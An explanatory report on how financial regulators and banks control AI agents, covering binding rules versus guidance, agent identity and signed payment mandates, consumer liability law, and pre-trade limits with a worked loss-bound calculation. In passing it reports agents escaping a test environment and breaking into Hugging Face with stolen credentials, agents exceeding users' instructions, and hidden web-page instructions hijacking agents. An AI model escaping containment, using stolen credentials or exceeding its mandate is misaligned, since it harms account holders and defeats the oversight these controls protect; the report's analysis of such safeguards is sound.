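# Finance's controls on AI agents and what other industries can take from them

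## Who sets the rules for automated decisions in finance, and which of them bind

Banks, brokers and exchanges let software make decisions that employees once made one at a time, such as whether to grant a loan or block a card payment, and when to sell a block of shares. This software can move large sums before anyone reviews its actions, so regulators have long told financial firms how to limit, check and stop it. In 2026 they began to apply those controls to AI agents, systems built on a language model that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, using tools or accounts, without a person approving each step. Hospitals, power companies and the makers of general-purpose agents face a similar problem, and finance is an obvious place for them to look for answers. They first need to know which of finance's controls are law and which are advice.

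In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the securities markets. Under its oversight, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulator funded by its member brokers, writes rules for brokers and disciplines those that break them. Three federal agencies supervise banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). In the European Union, the European Commission adopts detailed trading standards and national authorities enforce them.

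### Trading algorithms and AI agents

A trading algorithm is software that uses rules or a fitted model to decide the timing, price or size of orders. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 500,000 shares without pushing up the price. Its broker's algorithm splits the order into several hundred small ones and releases them through the day in proportion to other people's trading volume. The algorithm may time the orders badly, but it can only produce orders with a price, a size and a time, so a check outside the algorithm can compare those numbers with a limit.

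An AI agent can take a wider range of actions. A customer might ask a broker's agent to raise $20,000 for a house deposit by March and keep the tax bill low. The agent reads the account history, looks up tax rules, picks holdings to sell, places the orders, transfers the proceeds and emails the customer. Nobody specified that sequence beforehand. FINRA's *GenAI*, the generative AI section of its 2026 oversight report, defines agents as systems that plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". A cap on order size would still catch an absurdly large sale, but not a transfer to the wrong account or an email that discloses another customer's holdings. Each of those needs its own check.

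EU law defines algorithmic trading by whether a computer sets the terms of an order with little or no human involvement, so an AI agent that places orders would fall under it. Technical sophistication is not a good guide to risk. In *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, the OCC judges that a simple rules-based agent that is allowed to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

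This report uses five terms for controls. A hard limit blocks an action, and the person or agent attempting it cannot override the block. A soft limit gives a warning that the person or agent can dismiss. An approval breakpoint is a point in a workflow where the agent must wait for a person to decide. A kill switch stops an agent or algorithm at once and cancels its outstanding actions. Model risk management is the practice of listing, testing, independently challenging and monitoring the models a firm relies on.

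### Binding rules, guidance and voluntary frameworks

A rule is binding if a regulator can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it from the business for breaking the rule. The SEC's market access rule and the EU's algorithmic trading standard are both binding and require specific checks on orders. FINRA's Rule 3110 is also binding, but it is more general. It requires a broker to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business.

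Supervisory guidance is a regulator's account of how it thinks about a risk, addressed to firms or to the regulator's own examiners. A firm that departs from it has not broken the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, goes further than most guidance in disclaiming force, because the agencies promise that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The guidance can still matter indirectly. KPMG (2026) reads it to mean that supervisors will criticize a bank when its "insufficient" risk management is linked to an unsafe practice or a breach of some other law. A bank that ignores the guidance may therefore have to explain why if it suffers a large loss.

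Trade bodies, standards organisations and sometimes governments publish voluntary frameworks. The Futures Industry Association, a trade body, has published best practices for automated trading. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, for organisations in any sector. Such frameworks become legally binding only if a contract includes them or a regulator later uses them in its rules.

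| Instrument | Issuer and date | What it covers | Does it bind? | Does it name AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) | SEC, 2010 | Orders that brokers send, or let customers send, to US trading venues | Yes | No |
| Algorithmic trading standard (RTS 6) | European Commission, adopted 2016, applied from 2018 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | Yes | No |
| Rule 3110 (Supervision) | FINRA, 2014 | How brokers supervise their staff and business | Yes, in general terms | No |
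| Best practices for automated trading | Futures Industry Association, 2024 | Risk controls in futures markets | No, voluntary | No |
| 2026 oversight report, section on generative AI | FINRA, December 2025 | Brokers' use of generative AI | No new duty | Yes |
| Observations on AI agents | FINRA, January 2026 | Six types of agent at brokers | No new duty | Yes |
| Governance framework for agentic AI | Infocomm Media Development Authority, January 2026 | Organisations in any sector | No, voluntary | Yes |
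| Revised model risk guidance | OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, April 2026 | Statistical and financial models, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | No | Only to exclude them |
| Framework on "super intelligence" | OCC, November 2026 | Banks' use of AI, as examiners assess it | No | Yes |

Regulators wrote finance's precise, binding controls for trading algorithms. What they have written about AI agents is mostly guidance, and other texts that name agents are largely voluntary. An outsider who copies finance's approach to agents is therefore often copying a recommendation. The controls with a record of enforcement are the older ones for trading algorithms, which have a much narrower range of actions than agents.

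### What FINRA has told brokers

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, released on December 9, 2025, was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm Debevoise in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA lists seven risks. Agents may act without anyone validating or approving their actions. They may exceed the authority the user gave them or meant to give. Long chains of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace or explain. An agent working with sensitive data may unintentionally store, disclose or misuse it, and a general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge that an industry-specific task needs. A badly designed reward function, the score that a system learns to raise during training, could lead an agent to pursue results that hurt investors or markets. The familiar faults of generative AI (invented facts, bias and loss of privacy) also apply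 to agents.

Brokers already have limits on price and size that keep an algorithm within its authority, whatever its reasoning. These limits help much less with leaked files or untraceable decisions. For those, FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data, where to put a person in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to set guardrails that restrict what it does. FINRA attaches no threshold, number or deadline to any of these four suggestions.

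FINRA says only that firms "may wish to consider" whether agents raise new supervisory problems. Such advice tends to become stricter when others restate it. FINRA writes of "where to have" a person in the loop, but the law firm Debevoise tells its clients to determine where such oversight "is required", and it describes the passages on testing and monitoring as FINRA's "expanded expectations". A compliance officer who works from Debevoise's version will probably treat FINRA's list as a set of duties.

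FINRA followed the report in January 2026 with a note by Greg Ruppert, its chief regulatory operations officer. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes agents at member firms as moving from discussion into early practical use, and sorts them into six types:

- conversational agents
- software development agents
- fraud detection and prevention agents
- agents that watch for market abuse and money laundering
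- agents that automate business processes
- trade execution agents

Trade execution agents analyse market conditions, generate strategies and execute transactions, with varying levels of human oversight. They are the only agents that resemble the software for which regulators wrote the binding trading rules.

Ruppert also concedes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. The note nonetheless ends with a disclaimer that it creates no new legal requirements, offers no new interpretation of existing ones, and relieves firms of none of their existing obligations. So a broker that lets an agent sell a customer's shares without an approval breakpoint has broken no FINRA rule about agents. If the agent sells the wrong shares, FINRA can still ask whether the firm's supervisory system was reasonably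 designed, and can bring a case under Rule 3110 if it was not.

### Where the bank regulators stand

On April 17, 2026, the three bank agencies issued joint guidance that replaced a text from 2011. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies called "novel and rapidly evolving." The OCC said the agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In June, The Financial Express still described the request as a plan and noted that such requests impose no rules but gather views before the agencies decide whether to act. A commentator in American Banker complained that the guidance left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

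Supervisors were nevertheless questioning banks about AI. Pape reported that in September the umbrella group of state bank regulators published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI models. Its anonymous sources said the questions included whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks on their plans for recovering from a serious failure.

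On November 4 the OCC issued its own framework, and this one covers agents directly. Its title uses the term "super intelligence", which the OCC, following an executive order, now uses for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The term does not mean that a system is more capable than people. The framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow.

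Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the closest the OCC has come to a specification. Before deploying an agent, a bank may document what the agent is and is not for, who may invoke it, which data and systems it may reach, which actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The OCC words every item with "may" or "could". It has set no enforceable standard here and, on the law firm's reading, no supervisory expectation either. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it.

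In under seven months, the OCC went from excluding agents to giving its examiners a detailed way to review them. As of the start of December 2026, none of the table's US financial texts that cover agents by name creates a duty that a regulator could enforce.

### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, meaning that they apply to a firm whatever tool it uses. The advantages are that a firm remains responsible when it replaces an employee with an agent, and that the rules don't go out of date when the technology changes. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, supports this approach in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), arguing that examiners already have some tools for making sure that AI systems operate safely. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative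 AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while agents develop so fast, but holds that banks must address the risks anyway. The SEC's director of investment management gave advisers much the same message in October, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

Critics in Congress doubt that general duties will prevent harm in time. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, for the agency's view of agents that trade or advise through retail brokers, Law360 reported in *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. They asked about the responsibilities of brokers and the accountability of AI developers, whom FINRA's rules for brokers do not cover. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent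 policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, Law360 reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The argument applies beyond cyber risk, because a general duty prevents harm only if an examiner can tell a bank early that its controls fall short. If examiners must wait for stronger grounds, the duty takes effect mainly after the loss.

The dispute is about whether existing law is specific enough to stop an accident, since few people in it claim that agents fall outside that law. The history of trading favours the critics, because brokers already had general duties to supervise when the SEC decided in 2010 that specific checks on orders were also needed. But the SEC could write those checks because an order can be described by a few numbers. A regulator drafting the equivalent for agents would first have to decide which of their many kinds of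 action to count. That difficulty is a better defence of the OCC's caution than the newness of the technology.

The broadest call for new law came in a letter dated September 23, 2026, in which 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, urged congressional leaders to regulate AI. They wrote that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security" (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026). Their main evidence was a July breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They said that OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken in with stolen credentials, and that OpenAI had failed to monitor them adequately (Connecticut Daily Intel, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

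*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasted the letter with the approach of the bank agencies, which had spent the year excluding agents from their guidance. The contrast was fair in September, though the OCC's November framework has since weakened it. It also makes the letter sound more like a banking proposal than it was. According to Connecticut Daily Intel, the attorneys general want expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations of AI incidents with public findings, and safety leaders who are insulated from profit pressures. They also want Congress to leave state AI laws in place, such as the New York law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 1, 2027. All of this applies to the companies that build the models. It would change how OpenAI or Anthropic tests a model, but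 it would not limit what an agent built on that model may transfer from a customer's account. The bank that deployed the agent would still be responsible for the transfer under its existing general duties.

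## Giving an agent an identity, a mandate and someone who answers for it

A bank can hold an agent to a limit only if it knows that an agent is acting, which agent it is and what the user allowed. Banks often know none of this about the agents their customers use. In October 2026 US banks detected personal agents working inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Axios reported that some had gone beyond their users' instructions, though Beliūnas noted in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that the Axios report's most alarming claims remained unverified. Since the middle of that month JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab have restricted outside agents, mainly targeting those that log in with a password the customer has shared.

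On November 19 Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, advised people not to share their logins with AI agents, saying there was "insufficient assurance of safety" (Tan, *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance*, 2026). He added that a financial institution cannot tell whether an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is keeping to its mandate (AsiaOne, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, 2026). A mandate states in writing, in a form a machine can check, what an agent may do, for whom, up to what amount and until when.

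### Why a shared password is not enough

Setting up an agent properly, such as one that pays a customer's electricity bill each month, means registering it, giving it its own credentials, writing its mandate, linking it to a responsible person or firm, and making its authority temporary or easy to revoke.

A register entry records who built the agent, who operates it and which version is running. The runtime framework that MAS published earlier in 2026 includes such a registry. The version matters because an agent can change after a bank has approved it. In Daly's *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, advises companies to reassess their controls when they update the model, connect a new tool, change the prompt or widen the mandate. He advises putting more effort into reassessing the riskier changes.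 If the agent logs in as the customer, the bank can't register it, because the bank's records show only another visit by the customer.

If the agent has its own key, it can reach only the bill-payment service, and the bank can trace each payment to it. The customer's password would let the agent do anything she can do online, such as adding a new payee or changing her postal address. Using her password also interferes with the bank's fraud checks. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that industry speakers at a June conference said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. If the bank blocks the password, it locks out both the agent and the customer.

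Her mandate might name the electricity company as the only payee, allow up to $200 a month and end on June 30. A bank that holds the mandate can compare every payment with those terms. If she only types the terms into a chat with the agent, the bank never receives them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) described the same problem with shopping agents, where the bank can see how much the agent spent but may not know how much the shopper allowed.

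Someone also has to answer for the agent. Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for authentication, told Daly that an agent should be able to identify a verified individual who signed for its specific powers. This requires people to have digital identities that a bank can check. Sweden and Norway issue them, but the US federal government has left this to the states, whose efforts Shikiar says are not well coordinated. When a customer shares her password with a company the bank doesn't know, the bank can identify only her, and she answers for whatever the company does in her name.

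A key can expire with the mandate, and the customer or the bank can revoke it sooner. If the customer gives the agent her password instead, it keeps working until she changes it, and she cannot know how many copies the agent's operator has kept.

Banks already let customers give human helpers limited access to their accounts. Wells Fargo's "delegate tools", for example, let a customer limit which accounts an authorised representative can reach and which tasks they can perform. An agent that uses the customer's own password bypasses these limits.

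### What a bank would learn from Know Your Agent

In the same speech Chia announced plans for a protocol called Know Your Agent. The name echoes "know your customer", the identity checks that a bank makes on a new customer. According to AsiaOne, the protocol would give a bank the following information about an agent:

- its identity, and the person or company it represents
- the authority it has received
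- the mandate under which it operates
- its origins and reliability

Authority here means the power to act for the customer at all, and the mandate sets the limits of that power. The bank would use the information to decide what the agent may do, and would open a dedicated secure channel for it so that nobody has to share a password. For example, the bank might let an agent with a short track record read balances and a better-tested one make payments.

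An agent's identity and authority are easier to check than its reliability, because a cryptographic signature can prove the first two and there is no agreed measure of reliability. An agent from a reputable company, with a valid mandate, can still follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a web page. Under Know Your Agent, the bank would know whom to contact afterwards, but it would need limits and approvals to prevent the loss. Know Your Agent is only a proposal for now, and many financial institutions have no terms or channel for agents.

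MAS also plans a sandbox, or supervised trial, for two uses of agents. In corporate treasury, an agent could watch a company's cash and upcoming bills, decide when to move money and make permitted transfers using tokenised deposits (bank deposits recorded as digital tokens). The company would write the mandate and the bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction, so the bank's checks would still apply if the mandate were too generous. In payment services, a bank or payment company would verify the agent's identity and authority, then apply its risk controls before executing the payment.

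### How a signed payment mandate works

Technology companies and card networks are building mandates into online shopping. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note in a series from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), divide an agent's payment into three layers:

1. **Intent.** A language model turns a request, such as finding the cheapest copy of a new book, into a structured instruction.
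2. **Authorisation.** Fixed rules compare the instruction with the mandate, and with checks for fraud, money laundering and sanctions. If it fails, the system rejects it or sends it back to the agent for revision.
3. **Settlement.** A card network or bank payment system moves the money exactly as instructed.

The layers are separate because a language model can respond to the same request in different ways, while a payment system must apply the same rules every time and often cannot reverse the result. Davidovic and Tourpe offer the layers as a design principle, not as a description of all existing systems. The authorisation layer can stop a payment outside the mandate but not a bad choice within it, such as buying the wrong edition of the book at a permitted price.

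Their main example of an authorisation tool is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol that Google published in September 2025. It relies on mandates that users and merchants sign with cryptographic keys. If anyone changes a figure after signing, the signature no longer matches the mandate. The first version of AP2 had three kinds of mandate.

| Mandate | Who signs | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
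| Intent mandate | The user, if the agent is to buy while the user is away | Description of the purchase in plain language; permitted merchants; permitted products; whether the goods must be refundable; whether the user must confirm the cart; expiry time |
| Cart mandate | The merchant | Cart identifier; items and total price; accepted payment methods; merchant's name; expiry time |
| Payment mandate | The user, if present | Identifier of the payment request; total; chosen payment method; merchant; time of the mandate |

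Suppose a user wants running shoes that are out of stock. The agent drafts an intent mandate, which she checks and signs. When a merchant has the shoes, it returns a signed cart mandate that fixes the items and the price until a stated time. The payment mandate links her card to that cart and can show the card issuer that an agent took part and that she was absent. If she had been present, she would have approved the final cart and payment herself. Because she was away, she signed only the intent mandate, so its wording determines what she agreed to.

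The first version had no field for a price ceiling, so "under $90" had to go in the plain-language description. A payment system can check a price against a number, but a person or another model has to interpret a sentence, so a ceiling written only in the description is not a hard limit. Mandates in other industries should give each important limit its own field.

Visa and Mastercard have focused on the agent's identity. Davidovic and Tourpe describe programmes that register agents and give them signatures and network tokens, which stand in for card numbers, so that merchants can tell a legitimate agent from a malicious bot. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, the agent signs the web requests it sends to a merchant. Each signature covers the site and page address, an identifier for the agent's key, creation and expiry times, a random number that prevents anyone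 from reusing the message, and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The merchant uses the identifier to look up the agent's public key and check the signature. A valid signature proves which agent sent the request, but the merchant still needs a mandate to know what the user wanted.

### Tighter access for banks' own agents

Banks have far more control over the agents they build themselves. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported in November that several large and mid-sized banks were restricting these agents after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations.

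The banks are limiting how long an agent can keep working and putting passwords and records out of its reach. They are giving agents narrower credentials, restricting which systems agents can use and what they can do there, and managing them through existing identity and access programmes. They are also separating test environments from live systems and preparing fallbacks to keep a service running when its agent has to stop.

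A shorter working time limits how far an unnoticed fault can spread. An agent that never holds a password cannot leak it or use it for another purpose, and a separate service can hold the password and connect on the agent's behalf. Isolated test systems address the OpenAI failure most directly, because a model that breaks out of a test should have no route to live accounts. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and only one described the limits on working time, the protection of passwords and the fallbacks, so its report is better evidence of which controls banks are choosing than of how widely they use them.

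All of these measures work only if the bank can configure the agent. The bank cannot shorten the working time of a customer's agent or move that agent's secrets elsewhere, which helps explain why banks have blocked outside agents altogether.

### Who pays under US law

For personal bank accounts in the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, determine who bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer. If a thief uses a stolen card or password, Regulation E generally caps the customer's loss at $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, and at $500 if she reports it later. She can lose more if an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer.

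Giving someone credentials comes close to authorising whatever they do with them. Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that the person was no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable even if the person exceeds her instructions, for example if she lends her card to a relative to buy groceries and he buys a television.

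Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent does not count as one. If a company operates the agent, a court could decide that the customer gave her password to the company. If the agent runs on her own computer, a court could treat its transfers as hers. She would probably pay in both cases, but *AI in banking*, a guide from the banking software vendor Backbase, calls the question unresolved.

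Even on the banks' side, readings of the law differ. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade body for retail banks, argues that the Act's protection may not apply once a customer gives payment credentials to an agent. *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, an opinion piece in American Banker, takes a similar view and adds that liability could shift to the company behind the agent. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), however, warns that banks could end up paying for agents' mistakes, because Regulation E can make them liable for "errors", which include unauthorised transfers.

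A hacked agent raises a different problem from one that overspends. Suppose a thief steals the customer's password from the agent's operator and empties her account. She gave the password to the operator, not the thief, so she has a good argument that the transfer was unauthorised and that the caps on her liability apply. The official commentary also says that a bank cannot raise those caps by contract.

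### Who pays under UK and EU law

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. A record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove consent, so giving an agent a password is not, in itself, consent to every payment the agent makes.

A customer who shares her password with an agent may still lose her refund. She normally bears no more than €50 or £35 of an unauthorised payment, but she bears the full loss if she failed to protect her credentials, intentionally or through gross negligence. Sharing a password with an agent the bank has not approved could meet that test. Even then, unless she acted fraudulently, she owes nothing for payments made after she alerts the bank. She also owes nothing if the bank failed to require strong customer authentication, which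 means two independent proofs such as a password and a registered phone. UK law gives her the same protection for most online purchases.

A mandate would make these cases easier to decide. If a bank has agreed to accept a signed mandate as the customer's consent, a payment above the mandate's limit probably lacks consent, and the bank would owe a refund. But EU authentication rules generally require the customer's approval of an online payment to match a specific amount and payee, and a standing mandate to buy shoes from any shop contains neither.

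European law also licenses companies to start payments from a customer's bank account. If one of them starts an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault. The same arrangement could work for agents, because the customer would not have to find out whether the model, its operator or a hacker caused the loss.

### Banks' terms and the regulators' response

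US banks have tried to settle by contract who answers for an agent's actions. JPMorgan and Bank of America announced their policies in October, and Citi, PNC and Citizens followed in November, according to Braden Kelley's *AI Agent Liability* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report. Under Citi's terms, a customer who gives an outside AI tool access to her account is responsible for what the tool does, and for what hackers do if they break into it. The banks say they will not reverse transactions, even mistaken ones, started by automated assistants.

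PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the bank was telling customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. The new terms took effect on November 24, and customers did not have to sign anything. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) told them that the updated agreement would apply if they kept using the bank's online services.

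On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was among them. In July, the state had set up a Business and Consumer Services Agency, which includes its financial regulator. The agency's secretary, Rohit Chopra, who formerly ran the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, announced in August that it would investigate whether businesses' use of AI was undermining long-standing consumer protections (Orrick, 2026).

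The banks argue that they did not choose the agent, have no contract with its operator and often cannot tell an authorised action from a rogue one. If a bank had to refund every mistake, it would be insuring software it had never inspected. Citi says it wants customers to understand the risks of sharing credentials. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks had already warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

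Customers are even less able than banks to inspect an agent's security, and they cannot negotiate the terms. Citi also exempts its own agents from the added liability, so whether a customer is liable for a mistake could depend on whose agent made it. Citi can defend the difference because it can test and monitor its own agents, but the exemption also gives customers a reason to choose the bank's product over a competitor's. Beliūnas reports that the large banks are building their own agents while negotiating to sell access to outsiders. In the EU and the UK, a bank's terms for using a card or login must be objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, so a similar exemption there would need a justification based on risk.

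The banks have the better argument when an agent exceeds instructions they never saw, because Regulation E already makes customers liable when a human helper does the same. Their position on hacked agents is much weaker, since a contract cannot remove the caps on a customer's liability for theft. Their argument that they cannot see the customer's instructions will also weaken once customers can send mandates through secure channels. A bank could hardly blame the customer if it received a mandate and paid out more than the mandate allowed. It would also have to explain any refusal to receive mandates. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agent payments to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

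## Setting limits that an agent cannot exceed

A mandate sets out what an agent may do, but the bank still needs a way to stop the agent from doing more. In trading, this is usually a pre-trade control, an automatic check on an order's price, size, value or rate before it reaches the market. The check runs at a control point, which is outside the agent and which its actions must pass through before they take effect. A limit written only in the agent's prompt is much weaker, because the agent may misread it or a fraudster may persuade the agent to ignore it.

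Suppose a bank's agent refunds disputed fees and card charges. On a normal day it makes 2,000 refunds averaging €60, for a total of €120,000. The bank's payment system rejects any refund above €1,000, any refund after the twentieth in a minute, and any refund that would take the day's total above €200,000.

### What each type of limit catches and misses

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
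|---|---|---|
| Size per action | A refund of €6,000 in place of €60 | Any number of wrong refunds below the cap |
| Price range | An order to sell a €50 share for €5 | An order at a fair price for the wrong share |
| Total exposure | A long run of small payments or trades | Errors made before the total reaches the cap |
| Rate of messages | A loop that sends hundreds of requests a second | Errors at a normal pace |
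| Duplicate actions | A second payment of the same refund, after the agent receives no confirmation and tries again | A repeat with a different amount or reference |
| Permitted counterparties | A payment to an account that is not on the list | The wrong choice between two accounts on the list |

A refund has no market price, but the bank can compare it with the original charge. A €900 refund of a €40 charge would pass the size cap but fail that comparison. The duplicate check also works best when it uses the original charge, because a customer may have two separate €12 fees on the same day, and a check on the amount alone would reject the second refund.

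The list of permitted counterparties is probably the most useful limit for this agent. If the payment system sends refunds only to the account or card that paid the charge, a fraudster who takes control of the agent cannot send money to his own account.

### What US and EU law require

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identifier without any checks on their orders, a practice known as naked access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that adopted the rule, calculates that a malfunctioning algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

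The rule ended naked access. A broker must now have controls and procedures that are reasonably designed to:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- block orders that appear to be mistakes, because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders
- block orders that would break rules applying before an order is entered, including orders for securities that the broker or customer may not trade
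- restrict the trading systems to authorised people
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. It can use software from an exchange or an independent vendor, but the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that only the broker may adjust the controls, and that it cannot simply rely on the vendor's assurances. The one exception is that a broker may, by written contract, assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better. If a bank applied the same principle to agents, neither the customer using an agent nor the company supplying it could raise the agent's limits.

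The broker must review at least once a year how well the controls work. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The chief executive is therefore accountable for the limits, even though engineers and risk staff set them.

The EU's algorithmic trading standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, is more specific about the types of check. Article 15 requires price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and maximums for order value, order volume and the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that switches the trading system off after a strategy has run a preset number of times. The system stays off until a designated employee switches it back on.

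Firms must count an order towards their limits as soon as they send it. If they waited until the order traded, an algorithm could send hundreds more before the first one counted. Firms must also set limits on market and credit risk and, where appropriate, control exposure for each client, instrument, trader and desk, and for the whole firm.

Article 15 lets a firm submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the order and a designated person has to authorise it. The trader or agent therefore cannot exceed a hard limit on its own, but the firm can make an exception through a slow, documented process.

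Neither the US rule nor Article 15 sets a figure for any limit. They also don't require a list of permitted counterparties, since a trader on an exchange usually doesn't choose who takes the other side. The closest they come is restricting which securities someone may trade. An agent that makes payments needs a limit on who receives the money, and its designers will have to take that limit from the mandate.

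### Calculating the loss bound

The loss bound is the most an agent can lose before someone stops it. Suppose an agent can take at most *r* actions a minute, each worth at most *c*, and the bank needs *t* minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. In that time the agent can take at most *r* × *t* actions, worth at most *r* × *c* × *t* in all. If the bank also caps the total at *T*, the agent cannot exceed that either, so the smaller figure applies:

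**loss bound = the smaller of *T* and (*r* × *c* × *t*)**

The refund agent can pay 20 refunds of €1,000 every minute, or €20,000 in total. If the bank needs 5 minutes to stop it, the agent can pay out at most €100,000. If the bank needs 15 minutes, the rate limit would allow €300,000, but the daily cap holds the total to €200,000. The agent reaches that cap in ten minutes, so faster detection reduces the maximum payout only if the bank can stop the agent sooner than that. A bank that needs longer would do better to lower a cap.

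| Cap per refund | Refunds a minute | Minutes to stop | Rate term | Loss bound with a €200,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 20 | 15 | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| €1,000 | 20 | 5 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| €1,000 | 10 | 15 | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| €250 | 20 | 15 | €75,000 | €75,000 |

Cutting the cap per refund to €250 lowers the bound more than stopping the agent three times as fast. The average refund is €60, so the lower cap may affect few customers, though employees would have to handle every refund above it.

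The SEC's example has the same rate term, with 60,000 orders a minute worth $6,000 each for two minutes, but no total cap to limit the result. For a trading firm, the formula gives the value of the orders. The firm normally loses much less than that because it receives something in return, whereas a bank that pays a refund to the wrong person may lose the full amount.

Some details of the calculation are easy to get wrong. If the daily cap resets at midnight, a fault that starts a few minutes earlier can draw on two days' caps, and the refund agent could pay out the full €300,000 in 15 minutes. A cap on any 24-hour period prevents this. The time to stop must also account for refunds that the agent has sent but the bank has not yet paid. Above all, *t* has to be realistic, because a daily cap limits only each day's loss. If nobody notices a fault for 30 days, the agent could lose €6 million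 without exceeding the cap.

### How Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake

In 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Citigroup's London broker a total of £61.6 million over weak trading controls. The FCA supervises conduct in financial markets, and the PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large brokers. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe in unusual detail how an order passed through several layers of limits.

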